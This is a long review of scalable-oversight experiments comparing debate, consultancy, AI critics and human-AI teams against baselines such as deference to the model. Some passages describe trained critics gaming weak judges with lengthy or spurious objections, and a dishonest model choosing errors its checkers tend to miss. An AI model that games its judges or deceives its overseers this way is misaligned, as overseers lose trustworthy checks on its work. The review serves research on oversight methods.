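The models, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, are long out of date, but later studies reused the design, which caps every transcript at 900 words so that a debate doesn't win merely by giving the judge more to read.

Debate scored 28 points higher than no help, whether the judge was a person or a model. It scored 22 points higher than consultancy with the model judge but only 10 points higher with human judges, because consultancy helped people much more than it helped the model. The choice of baseline therefore affects whether debate appears to work better with model judges than with human ones.

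A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, about 17 points more than after a debate. The debaters had the story too, so asking one of them for its answer would probably have given a similar score. Hidden-text experiments generally have this problem. They show that debaters can pass evidence to a judge who lacks it, but outside the experiment, people could usually give the judge the text. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage comes from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

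Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is evidence in debate's favor, since training would push models towards persuasiveness. But the size of debate's lead over consultancy also depends partly on how persuasive the researchers made the consultant.

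### How much the replies contribute

The original case for debate relies on each side exposing the other's mistakes. Better results from debate than from assigned consultancy cannot show that this happened, because a debate judge also hears a case for both answers and can compare them.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated these effects on the same kind of hidden-text questions. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads the case for each answer on a separate occasion, and the researchers average the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

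| Method | Judge's accuracy | What differs from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 68% | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | A case for each answer |
| Double consultancy | 75% | Both cases read together |
| Debate | 77% | Replies, and models trained to debate |

Seven of the nine points by which debate beat assigned consultancy therefore came without any replies. The other two may not come from replies either, because judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could answer the other. The models were also trained differently, the debaters to win debates and the consultants to win single consultancies.

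The effect of that training is the better argument for debate in this study. As the debaters trained, their judge's accuracy rose by 4 points, and they ended up quoting almost twice as many words from the story. The consultants quoted less as they trained, and their judge's accuracy did not improve.

The choice of judge also affects the baseline. Before any extra training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. A judge who always agrees scores 50% in an assigned consultancy, so an agreeable judge makes debate look better by comparison. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human judgments from earlier studies to reduce this tendency, which made the baseline harder to beat.

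Double consultancy beat debate in 8 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and dataset that Jiang and colleagues tested. In those cases, letting the models respond to each other made the judge's job harder.

### When the debaters' only advantage is ability

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three were reading tasks in which the article was hidden from the judge. The other six covered subjects such as science, mathematics, logic and questions about images, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These six are closer to the problem oversight has to solve, where the judge has the information but may not be able to use it.

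Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine tasks, but on tasks where no article was hidden from the judge, it had no consistent advantage over the unaided judge. Consultancy is probably a weak baseline, so the researchers say strong evidence for debate would have been a clear win over the unaided judge or, on the reading tasks, a score as good as that of a judge with the article, but they found neither.

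Changing the number of turns, giving the judge worked examples, adding step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several arguments all made little difference. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller than in earlier work.

### The case for open consultancy

Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that researchers should replace assigned consultancy with open consultancy and check that debate improves on it. Open consultancy is simpler than debate and much closer to ordinary RLHF, in which a model gives the answer it prefers and earns a reward if the answer is convincing. If true answers are usually easier to argue for, this reward will teach the model to choose them.

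In Roger's version, people accept the trained model's chosen answer, and the judge only provides rewards during training. This could beat debate when the judge is erratic, because one bad verdict can decide a single debate wrongly, while a model trained on many verdicts can learn which kind of answer convinces the judge more often.

A researcher who had used assigned consultancy defended it in a reply to Roger's post. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing with it, without supervising it. Assigning answers at random removes this option, so any accuracy above 50% must come from the arguments or from what the judge already knew. The researcher also argued that, to be fair, open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its own answer.

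Assigned consultancy helps to show whether an opponent makes arguments easier to judge, while open consultancy helps to show whether debate is a better way to use the model. Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a baseline for "debugging" debate, but often read debate papers as being about how to use an untrusted expert, for which the baseline should be the strongest alternative to debate.

Open consultancy at first appeared to do badly in the 2024 study by Kenton's team. Roger pointed out that the weak judges would have scored higher if they had simply trusted the consultant. The team checked its code and found that the consultant had mistakenly been defending the answer that the weak judge's model would have chosen, not its own. After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as the consultant answering alone, and more accurate than in open debate, where one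 debater defends the answer it would choose and another opposes it. The mistake had made the baseline too weak, and comparing it with the strong model alone exposed the problem.

### Accuracy and the training signal

The team replied that the judge's verdict still matters because the model would receive it as feedback in training. A judge can be accurate and still give poor feedback. Kenton and colleagues reported that judges in open consultancy were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or the wrong answer. In open debate, judges accepted somewhat fewer of the model's right answers but far fewer of its wrong ones.

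Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. In a consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of its answers, right or wrong. In a debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. These numbers are invented:

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 19 | 10 |
| Judge's accuracy | 77% | 74% |

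The judge is more accurate with consultancy than with debate, but consultancy would reward the model for almost twice as many mistakes. A judge who accepted every answer would score 80% and reward all 20 mistakes.

Sudhir and colleagues turned this concern into a measure in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*. The **agent score difference** is the score a model gets for arguing for the truth minus the score it gets for arguing for a falsehood. If the model scores 1 when the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise, the difference in this example is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 for consultancy and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for debate. A protocol with a difference of 0 gives the model no incentive to argue for the truth, however accurate the judge is.

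When researchers assign right and wrong answers equally often, this measure and accuracy agree. If the judge accepts a share *c* of right answers and a share *w* of wrong ones, then

accuracy = ½*c* + ½(1 − *w*) = ½ + ½(*c* − *w*).

In the study by Khan and colleagues, the model judge's accuracy of 54% after consultancy thus corresponds to a difference of 0.08, and its accuracy of 76% after debate corresponds to 0.52. The two measures can give conflicting results when the model chooses its own answers and is usually right, because most of the judge's accuracy then comes from the model.

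### Adding a critic to open consultancy

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate was open consultancy with a critic added. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree. The judge saw the whole problem.

The original study covered five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. In a June 2026 update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added three pairings on mathematics. The scores are macro-F1, multiplied by 100:

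| Task and models (strong / judge) | Solution only | Open consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
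| Math, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Math, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Math, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In the first three rows, debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points. In the next two rows, which are the other pairings from the original study, debate made no significant difference. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. With Gemini, for instance, the judge approved a wrong solution on 18.3% of all problems after consultancy and on 8.3% after debate. Rejections of correct solutions changed little.

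A single critique did about as well as full debate wherever debate helped, and it cost less than the consultant's full defense. Excluding the cost of the solution, a critique and verdict cost about 2 cents per programming problem with the larger Qwen models, compared with 3.5 cents for consultancy and 6 cents for full debate. With Opus, the costs were $0.76, $1.48 and $1.55, respectively.

The mathematics results show that even open consultancy can be too weak a baseline. Debate beat it with all three pairings, by 15.5, 6.4 and 3.4 points. But judges did better when they saw only the solution than when they also read the consultant's defense, which often led them to approve mistakes. Compared with showing the solution alone, debate was 4.9 points better with the larger Qwen models, 0.4 worse with gpt-oss and 5.0 worse with the smaller Qwen models. Studies in which a judge checks an answer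 should therefore include a condition where the judge sees the answer without any arguments.

### A gain that shrank when the baseline improved

The 14-point gain on code also depended on how the researchers had instructed the judge. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and to work through an example independently. The researchers tried a simpler prompt, then replaced the 35B judge with the same 122B model that was debating:

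| Judge and prompt | Open consultancy | Full debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 2 |

The debate score barely changed, while the consultancy score rose by almost 13 points. The last gain is not statistically significant. Elasky and colleagues treat 7 points as the more reliable estimate for the weaker judge, so they report gains of 7 to 16 points. The simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every condition, so it isn't better in general. Researchers should tune the judge's prompt separately for each method, on problems outside the test.

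A reader of the June update objected to the choice of score. Macro-F1 favors judges who approve and reject in balanced proportions, and consultancy makes judges approve too much. If half the solutions are right and two judges guess at random, one who approves half of them gets a macro-F1 of 0.50 and one who approves 90% gets 0.40, although both judges are right half the time.

Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy, which debate raised by 10.8 points with Gemini, 10.9 with Opus and 7.6 with the larger Qwen models on code, so the effect is real but smaller than it appears in macro-F1. For the Qwen judge, they calculated that the difference in approval rates would account for only about 1 point of the 14-point gain.

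Faulty answer keys can also bias a comparison. In earlier experiments by Elasky and colleagues on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, judges who saw a debate approved 90% of the solutions that the benchmark marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The team traced this to errors in the benchmark, such as tests that contradicted the instructions, and later found problems in 57% of its tasks. Such errors can affect methods unequally, because a debate draws attention to the points where the instructions and tests conflict.

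### Whether the judge improved on the critic

The critic gives a verdict of its own when it agrees or disagrees with the solution. Anyone who trusts the critic could use that verdict and dispense with the judge. The error rates that Elasky and colleagues report make it possible to compare this option with the debate, and with approving every solution:

| Task and models | Approve everything | Judge, solution only | Judge after debate | Critic alone |
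|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini | 63% | 76% | 92% | 91% |
| Logic, Opus | 61% | 63% | 81% | 78% |
| Code, larger Qwen | 74% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Code, gpt-oss | 68% | 83% | 83% | 80% |
| Code, smaller Qwen | 65% | 75% | 78% | 76% |

Debate easily beats deferring to the proposer, which means approving everything, but it does not clearly beat deferring to the critic. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's accuracy ranged from 1.5 points below the critic's to 2.6 points above it. The largest lead, with Opus, is about three puzzles out of 119. With gpt-oss, the judge beat the critic by 3 points, but it was just as accurate without a critic.

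The gain over consultancy in these experiments therefore comes mostly from asking the strong model to check a solution rather than defend it. The researchers come close to this conclusion in their update, which says the judge was probably "rubber stamping" the critic's verdict. That phrase may be slightly too strong. A judge who always copied the critic would have a recall (the share of cases of a given kind that the judge identifies correctly) of 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the figures were 0.875 and 0.466. The judge sometimes overruled the critic, but doing so introduced about as many errors as it corrected.

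Some judges ignored good criticism. In one programming problem, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that the solution failed when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table that showed the program handling zero as a special case, which the code did not do, and approved the solution with 99% confidence. According to an AI reviewer that labelled a sample of transcripts, this judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate.

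A judge that doesn't improve accuracy may still protect against a dishonest critic. These experiments didn't test this protection, because nobody trained or instructed the critics to mislead. A reader of the update complained that the method was closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to adversarial debate. Researchers who want to claim that the judge matters should score the critic alone, and then test what happens when the critic argues against solutions it can identify as correct.

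### When training rewards the critic for winning

In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic had a reason to mislead because it earned a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. In early runs, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words to stop this, and they expect critics to exploit the judge unless such measures are in place.

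With the limit, the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer than in ordinary training, where it read the solution without a critic. This baseline is close to open consultancy as Roger described it, so the result is some of the best evidence that debate can improve the training signal. However, counting training steps does not compare the two methods evenly, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems.

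An extra round of argument also mattered here, unlike in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but letting the proposer answer the critique offset this. So even if replies rarely change an ordinary judge's verdicts, they may still be useful when the judge is very weak and the models are learning to fool it.

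Another training study, by Wells and colleagues, was less encouraging. According to Kenton and colleagues, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the problems in that study were easier than their own, and that its model could solve most of them before training.

### People and models as judges

Most of these experiments used a model as the judge. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested whether people respond to debate in the same way. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers collected decisions from 507 people and several models. Individual human judges became 16 points more accurate after a debate but did not improve after an assigned consultancy.

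Groups of people gained slightly more. With votes weighted by confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Both figures use the same voting rule, so pooling alone doesn't explain the difference. Discussing the debate with one another afterwards did not improve people's accuracy further.

The results for models were mixed, partly because of their starting accuracy. Without instructions about what to believe, five commercial models were already right 85% to 93% of the time, so debate had little room to help, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. In another condition, the researchers told the models to start from a true belief about the topic in half the cases and a false one in the rest, much like the human judges. Accuracy then began near 50%. It rose by 9.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.1 for GPT-4o, and changed by less than 2 points for the other three.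 The paper's title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, which is too sweeping because Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did so in this condition.

Debate did more harm with small open-weight models. Without instructed beliefs, all three became less accurate, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below chance. A protocol that fails in experiments using small models as stand-ins for people might still work with human judges.

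These comparisons measure how much debate changed each judge's answers. They cannot show whether the judges would have done better by accepting Opus 4.5's own answer, which may be a hard baseline to beat on factual questions.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4 show why the baselines must include the unaided judge. Before reading any arguments, it scored about 85% in both conditions. Its accuracy fell to 78.9% after debate and 76.6% after consultancy, so a comparison of only those two figures would put debate ahead by about 2 points and leave out the drop in both.

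## Comparing AI-assisted people with the AI alone

Comparing AI-assisted people with people working alone shows whether the AI helps them, while comparing AI-assisted people with the AI alone shows whether the people add anything to the AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call a gain over people alone **human augmentation** and a gain over both people alone and the AI alone **human-AI synergy**.

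In one experiment in their review, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI's predictions, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The combination was therefore 14 points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. With the same set-up and pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73% alone and the combination scored 90%, which was better than either.

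### What two reviews of human-AI experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured different things, so the researchers divided each difference in average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores. The result, with a correction for small samples, is called Hedges' *g*. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

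In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their first review, this time covering generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Almost none of these papers were in the first review.

| Human-AI combination compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

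In both reviews, AI helped people, but on average it would have been better to use whichever of the two was stronger.

The 2024 result reversed when people working alone outperformed the AI. In those cases, combinations did better than either people or the AI alone (+0.46), but where the AI was stronger, they did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose among fixed options (−0.27), as judges do in most oversight experiments. They did better when people created content such as text or images (+0.19), though this gain was not significantly different from zero.

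Choosing "the better of the two" in hindsight makes the baseline slightly too hard to beat, but this is unlikely to explain a loss as large as 0.54.

The 2024 review gave some reason to expect the loss to disappear with newer AI. *Confirmation bias* notes that the review found no overall effect among its most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 review found a loss again, although dropping eight outlying experiments shrank it from −0.35 to −0.20. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis because such experiments may differ in other ways. They also acknowledge that their AI agents could have misread papers, though a second AI agent from another model family found no errors when it rechecked the figures from 30 papers.

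Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 review included a score for the AI alone, so most experiments on working with generative AI cannot show whether the people contributed anything.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

One early oversight experiment measured the AI alone, and people seemed to add a lot to its performance. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) chose tasks on which their model was better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Participants answered either exam questions on many subjects or questions about a 5,000-word story with a five-minute limit. They could discuss each question with the model, which had the full story.

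| Method | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On exam questions, AI-assisted people scored 18 points higher than the model answering directly, but only 10 points higher than the model with better prompting. Because the AI-alone baseline depends on prompting, researchers should use the best prompting they can find.

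Two features of the experiment favored the people. On each of the two tasks, Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants because that person did far better unaided than the others (84% and 89%) and beat the model. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. The researchers wanted to study people who knew less than the model, but they acknowledge that the exclusion makes failures of the method harder to see. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which nobody can do in real oversight. This probably mattered little, because accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

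*Confirmation bias* suggests in its reanalysis that participants may have answered the exam questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. They sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On story questions, conversation length made no difference. This pattern does not prove that participants deferred in this way, because people may also talk longer about harder questions.

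A rough calculation suggests that the rule could account for the whole exam result. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the questions and guess among four options on the rest. They would then score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 57%,

which is what they scored alone. If they accept the model's direct answer instead of guessing, and it is right 57.2% of the time on those questions, they score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 76%.

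The actual score was 75.4%. The calculation favors the rule, because it assumes that people can always tell which answers they know and that the model does no worse on questions that people find hard. For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%. Participants said they asked the model for quotations on these questions and checked them against the story, which is closer to real oversight.

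Under this rule, people improve on the model only where they know the answer and the model gets it wrong. In the calculation, people know the answers to 43% of the exam questions and the model gets 43% of those wrong, so the gain is 18 points. If a better model correctly answered 95% of the questions that people know, the gain would fall to 2 points, even though people knew just as much as before.

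### Two experiments with questions that people rarely know

The reanalysis team also ran two experiments, with questions chosen so that participants would seldom know the answers. Each question had two options, and the model answered 75% of the questions correctly.

In the first, people did 4 points worse with the model's help than the model did alone. Half of the 192 participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. According to *Confirmation bias*, this group scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's 75%, while the other group scored 69%, which was significantly lower. The arguments improved accuracy only on questions the model had got wrong. But the group without them had better Brier scores, because its members trusted the model more and the model was usually right.

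Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of them still answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model that was good at deceiving people.

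The second experiment gave people internet access and more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list GPT-4 had written of things to look up when checking its answer. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, so the guidance did not help, and neither group beat the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer.

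The guidance was partly to blame, since experts thought only 39% of the lines of research it suggested would help a non-expert find the right answer. Participants in both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

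Ten more people answered the questions with web search and no AI, and they also averaged 73%. GPT-4's answers may therefore not have helped people either. This baseline is too weak to show whether they did, because the researchers did not assign the ten at random and their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, which gives their average a standard error of nearly 4 points. Two of the ten scored higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers.

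The researchers say that their results concern these simple protocols and reveal little about the prospects of scalable oversight in general.

### The error rate at which checking beats deference

Whether judges beat deference depends on how often the model is wrong as well as on how good they are. Let *e* be the model's error rate. Suppose judges are right a share *r* of the time when the model is right, and a share *w* of the time when it is wrong. Their accuracy is

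(1 − *e*)*r* + *ew*,

while deference scores 1 − *e*. The difference between the two is

*ew* − (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*).

The first term is the errors that judges correct, and the second is the right answers that they spoil. Judges come out ahead only if the model's error rate is above

(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r* + *w*).

If *r* = 85% and *w* = 40%, the break-even error rate is 0.15/0.55, or 27%. The same judges can then lose badly or win easily:

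| Model's error rate | Judges | Deference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.5% | 90% |
| 25% | 73.75% | 75% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 50% |

In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, participants were right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, so *w* was 38%. Their overall accuracy of 71% then implies that *r* was about 82%. These values give a break-even error rate of 32%. The model was wrong only 25% of the time, so participants were less accurate than if they had always accepted its answer.

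As models improve, avoiding false alarms becomes more important than catching errors. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a judge who corrects every error but also overturns more than one in 19 of the right answers is less accurate than one who always defers to the model.

### Tests in which half the answers are wrong

Many oversight experiments make half of the answers wrong, as assigned consultancy does. Deference then scores 50%, and judges beat it whenever *r* + *w* is above 100%, which requires only some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Such a test detects that ability well because it contains many right and many wrong answers. But judges who beat deference in the test would not necessarily beat it in use, where the model may be wrong 10% of the time.

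The overall score from a balanced test is not enough to work this out. These three judges would all score 62.5%:

| Right when the model is right | Right when the model is wrong | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 14% |
| 85% | 40% | 27% |
| 40% | 85% | 41% |

Researchers who use balanced tests should therefore report *r* and *w* separately, so that readers can calculate the result for any error rate.

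That calculation assumes judges behave the same way at every error rate. But people who learn that a model is usually right may check it less carefully, which would lower *w*. Errors that researchers plant may also be easier or harder to notice than a model's own.

People can also catch an error without correcting it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. If every caught error were corrected and every wrong objection introduced an error, the break-even error rate would be 0.10/0.54, or 19%. But the experts often recognised a faulty AI rating without changing their own, so the real figure could be higher.

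### Giving people only the low-confidence cases

An AI that is too accurate overall for people to improve on may still have a high error rate on some questions. Jain and colleagues used this to check facts more accurately than the AI alone. Their AI judged 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers and was right on 87.7% of them. Individual people averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote of the several people who rated each sentence was right on 80.6%.

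The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and treated the agreement among its verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI's accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the people's majority vote scored 71.3%. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3%, 1.6 points more than the AI alone. When people could also see the search results and evidence the AI had found, the score rose to 91.3%.

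The cut-off for low confidence was among those that worked best on these same sentences, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. A range of other cut-offs also gave better results than the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on that choice.

Showing people evidence helped at first, but showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict began to do harm. Researchers running a long study should therefore measure the unaided baseline again later, since a score from the first week may be out of date.

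This method needs an AI whose confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. It offers little protection against one that is confidently wrong, or that misleads people on purpose.

### Whether an untrusted model's accuracy is a fair baseline

An untrusted model may make errors on purpose, so its test accuracy could be a poor guide to the risk of deferring to it. One could conclude from this that researchers should compare assisted people only with unaided people.

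When a person must make the decision anyway, the right comparison is between people with AI help and people without it. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where an AI does not share human values. Courts are an example. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study in which 66 law students checked whether default judgments met the legal requirements. On requirements that took long document searches to check, AI help cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34% compared with unaided students.

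Oversight of an untrusted model is different, because people who appear to check its answers may be deferring to them. Their average accuracy would then be as misleading as the model's. Leaving out the comparison with accepting every answer the model gives would hide this problem.

It is better to report accuracy separately for the cases where the model is wrong. People who always defer to the model are correct in 100% of the cases where it is right (*r*) and 0% of the cases where it is wrong (*w*). Any form of checking lowers *r* somewhat to raise *w*, and reporting both shows by how much. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, overall accuracy hid the most useful finding for oversight, which was that arguments for both sides helped people when the model was wrong.

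The harm that each kind of mistake does can then enter the calculation. If accepting a wrong answer is *C* times as harmful as rejecting a right one, checking is worthwhile when the model's error rate is above

(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r* + *Cw*).

With *r* = 85%, *w* = 40% and *C* = 10, the break-even error rate falls from 27% to less than 4%.

But a *w* measured on honest mistakes may be too optimistic about a dishonest model, which could choose the errors that its judges are most likely to miss. The researchers need errors that someone has selected or designed to fool the judges. Some tasks allow a stronger guarantee. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* limits how often a reviewer accepts a false claim, whatever the model does, and separately considers how often the reviewer accepts a true one. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all of its 20 requirements when it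 breaks one. A reviewer who picks a requirement at random and checks it correctly has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the problem, however persuasive the model is. Five checks picked independently find it 23% of the time. The guarantee requires fixed records to check against, which many oversight tasks lack.

### AI critics with and without people

The same two questions arise when an AI criticises another AI's work and a person decides which criticisms to keep. The best-known early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

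CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, even though the people planting them had tried to choose bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss. Contractors wrote much more thorough reviews with CriticGPT's comments than without them. These assisted reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer trivial complaints and invented bugs. Jain and colleagues say that the team could not exceed the AI's own performance, which is true of thoroughness but leaves out the drop in false criticisms.

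A critic can also avoid false criticisms by making fewer comments, but then it misses more bugs. To show that people add something, researchers therefore have to compare the team with a critic adjusted to be equally cautious. McAleese and colleagues did this by varying how many points CriticGPT raised. The team balanced thoroughness against false criticisms better than CriticGPT did at any setting.

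Another comparison in the CriticGPT paper is harder to interpret. The researchers ran CriticGPT on answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the criticism and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without criticisms, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% appears to cover all the "flawless" answers. If CriticGPT reported problems in a quarter of the answers, both methods would have found that 6% of all the answers were bad. CriticGPT would still have saved work, since people would have had to reread only a quarter of the answers.

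More recent experiments suggest that people add less to the AI's accuracy. In the 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, judges that read an AI critic's comments were about as accurate as the critic was in its own verdicts, though these judges were models rather than people.

People may add more when the task is to find as many problems as possible. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. They judged that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. Adding any reviewer can only lengthen the list of points, so a fair test compares adding one kind of reviewer with adding the other. Two people made the same criticism 3.4% of the time, a person and an AI 5.1%, and two AIs 20.9%. Someone who already has an AI review will therefore usually get more new points from a person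 than from a second AI, while someone with a human review will get almost as many from an AI as from another person.

A survey from a large artificial intelligence conference supports the same conclusion. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. Yet 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. These are opinions about what a person would have noticed, so they are weaker evidence than a count of the errors each reviewer found.

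## Making the two sides of a comparison equal and measuring the difference

Even against the right baseline, a gain is misleading if the new method had easier questions, later news or better prompts. Researchers should keep everything the same except what the claim is about. Signs of a difference usually appear in a paper's methods section, often without comment:

| What should be equal | Signs of a difference |
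|---|---|
| Questions | The scores come from different papers, or the researchers dropped each method's failed runs separately |
| Date of the forecast | People forecast months before the model did |
| Information | Only one side saw an article, a market price or the other side's forecast |
| Tools | Only one side could search the web or run code |
| Time and effort | Only the unaided people had a time limit, or one method made more model calls |
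| Prompts and settings | The new method has a page of instructions and the baseline has one line |
| Scoring | Different graders or software marked the two sides |

A difference between the two sides is a problem only if the claim doesn't mention it. For example, a study of a new search tool has to give the tool to only one side.

Scoring is easy to overlook because it happens after the models have answered. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the software rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text. On one set of school mathematics problems, this raised a model's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% with identical output.

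### Questions, dates and information

Failed runs can cause two methods to be scored on different questions. Suppose a method crashes on the ten hardest of 100 questions and gets 72 of the other 90 right. It scores 80% if the researchers leave out the crashes and 72% if they count them as errors. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each pair of models only on problems with valid results in every condition. They also had the judge assess the same solution in each condition, so that a lucky solution could not favor one method.

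In tests on past events, the two sides may answer identical questions but know different things. A question's inclusion in the test can itself be a clue to the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a 2025 test includes only questions with known answers, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. People who forecast in 2021 did not have that clue. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this kind of problem.

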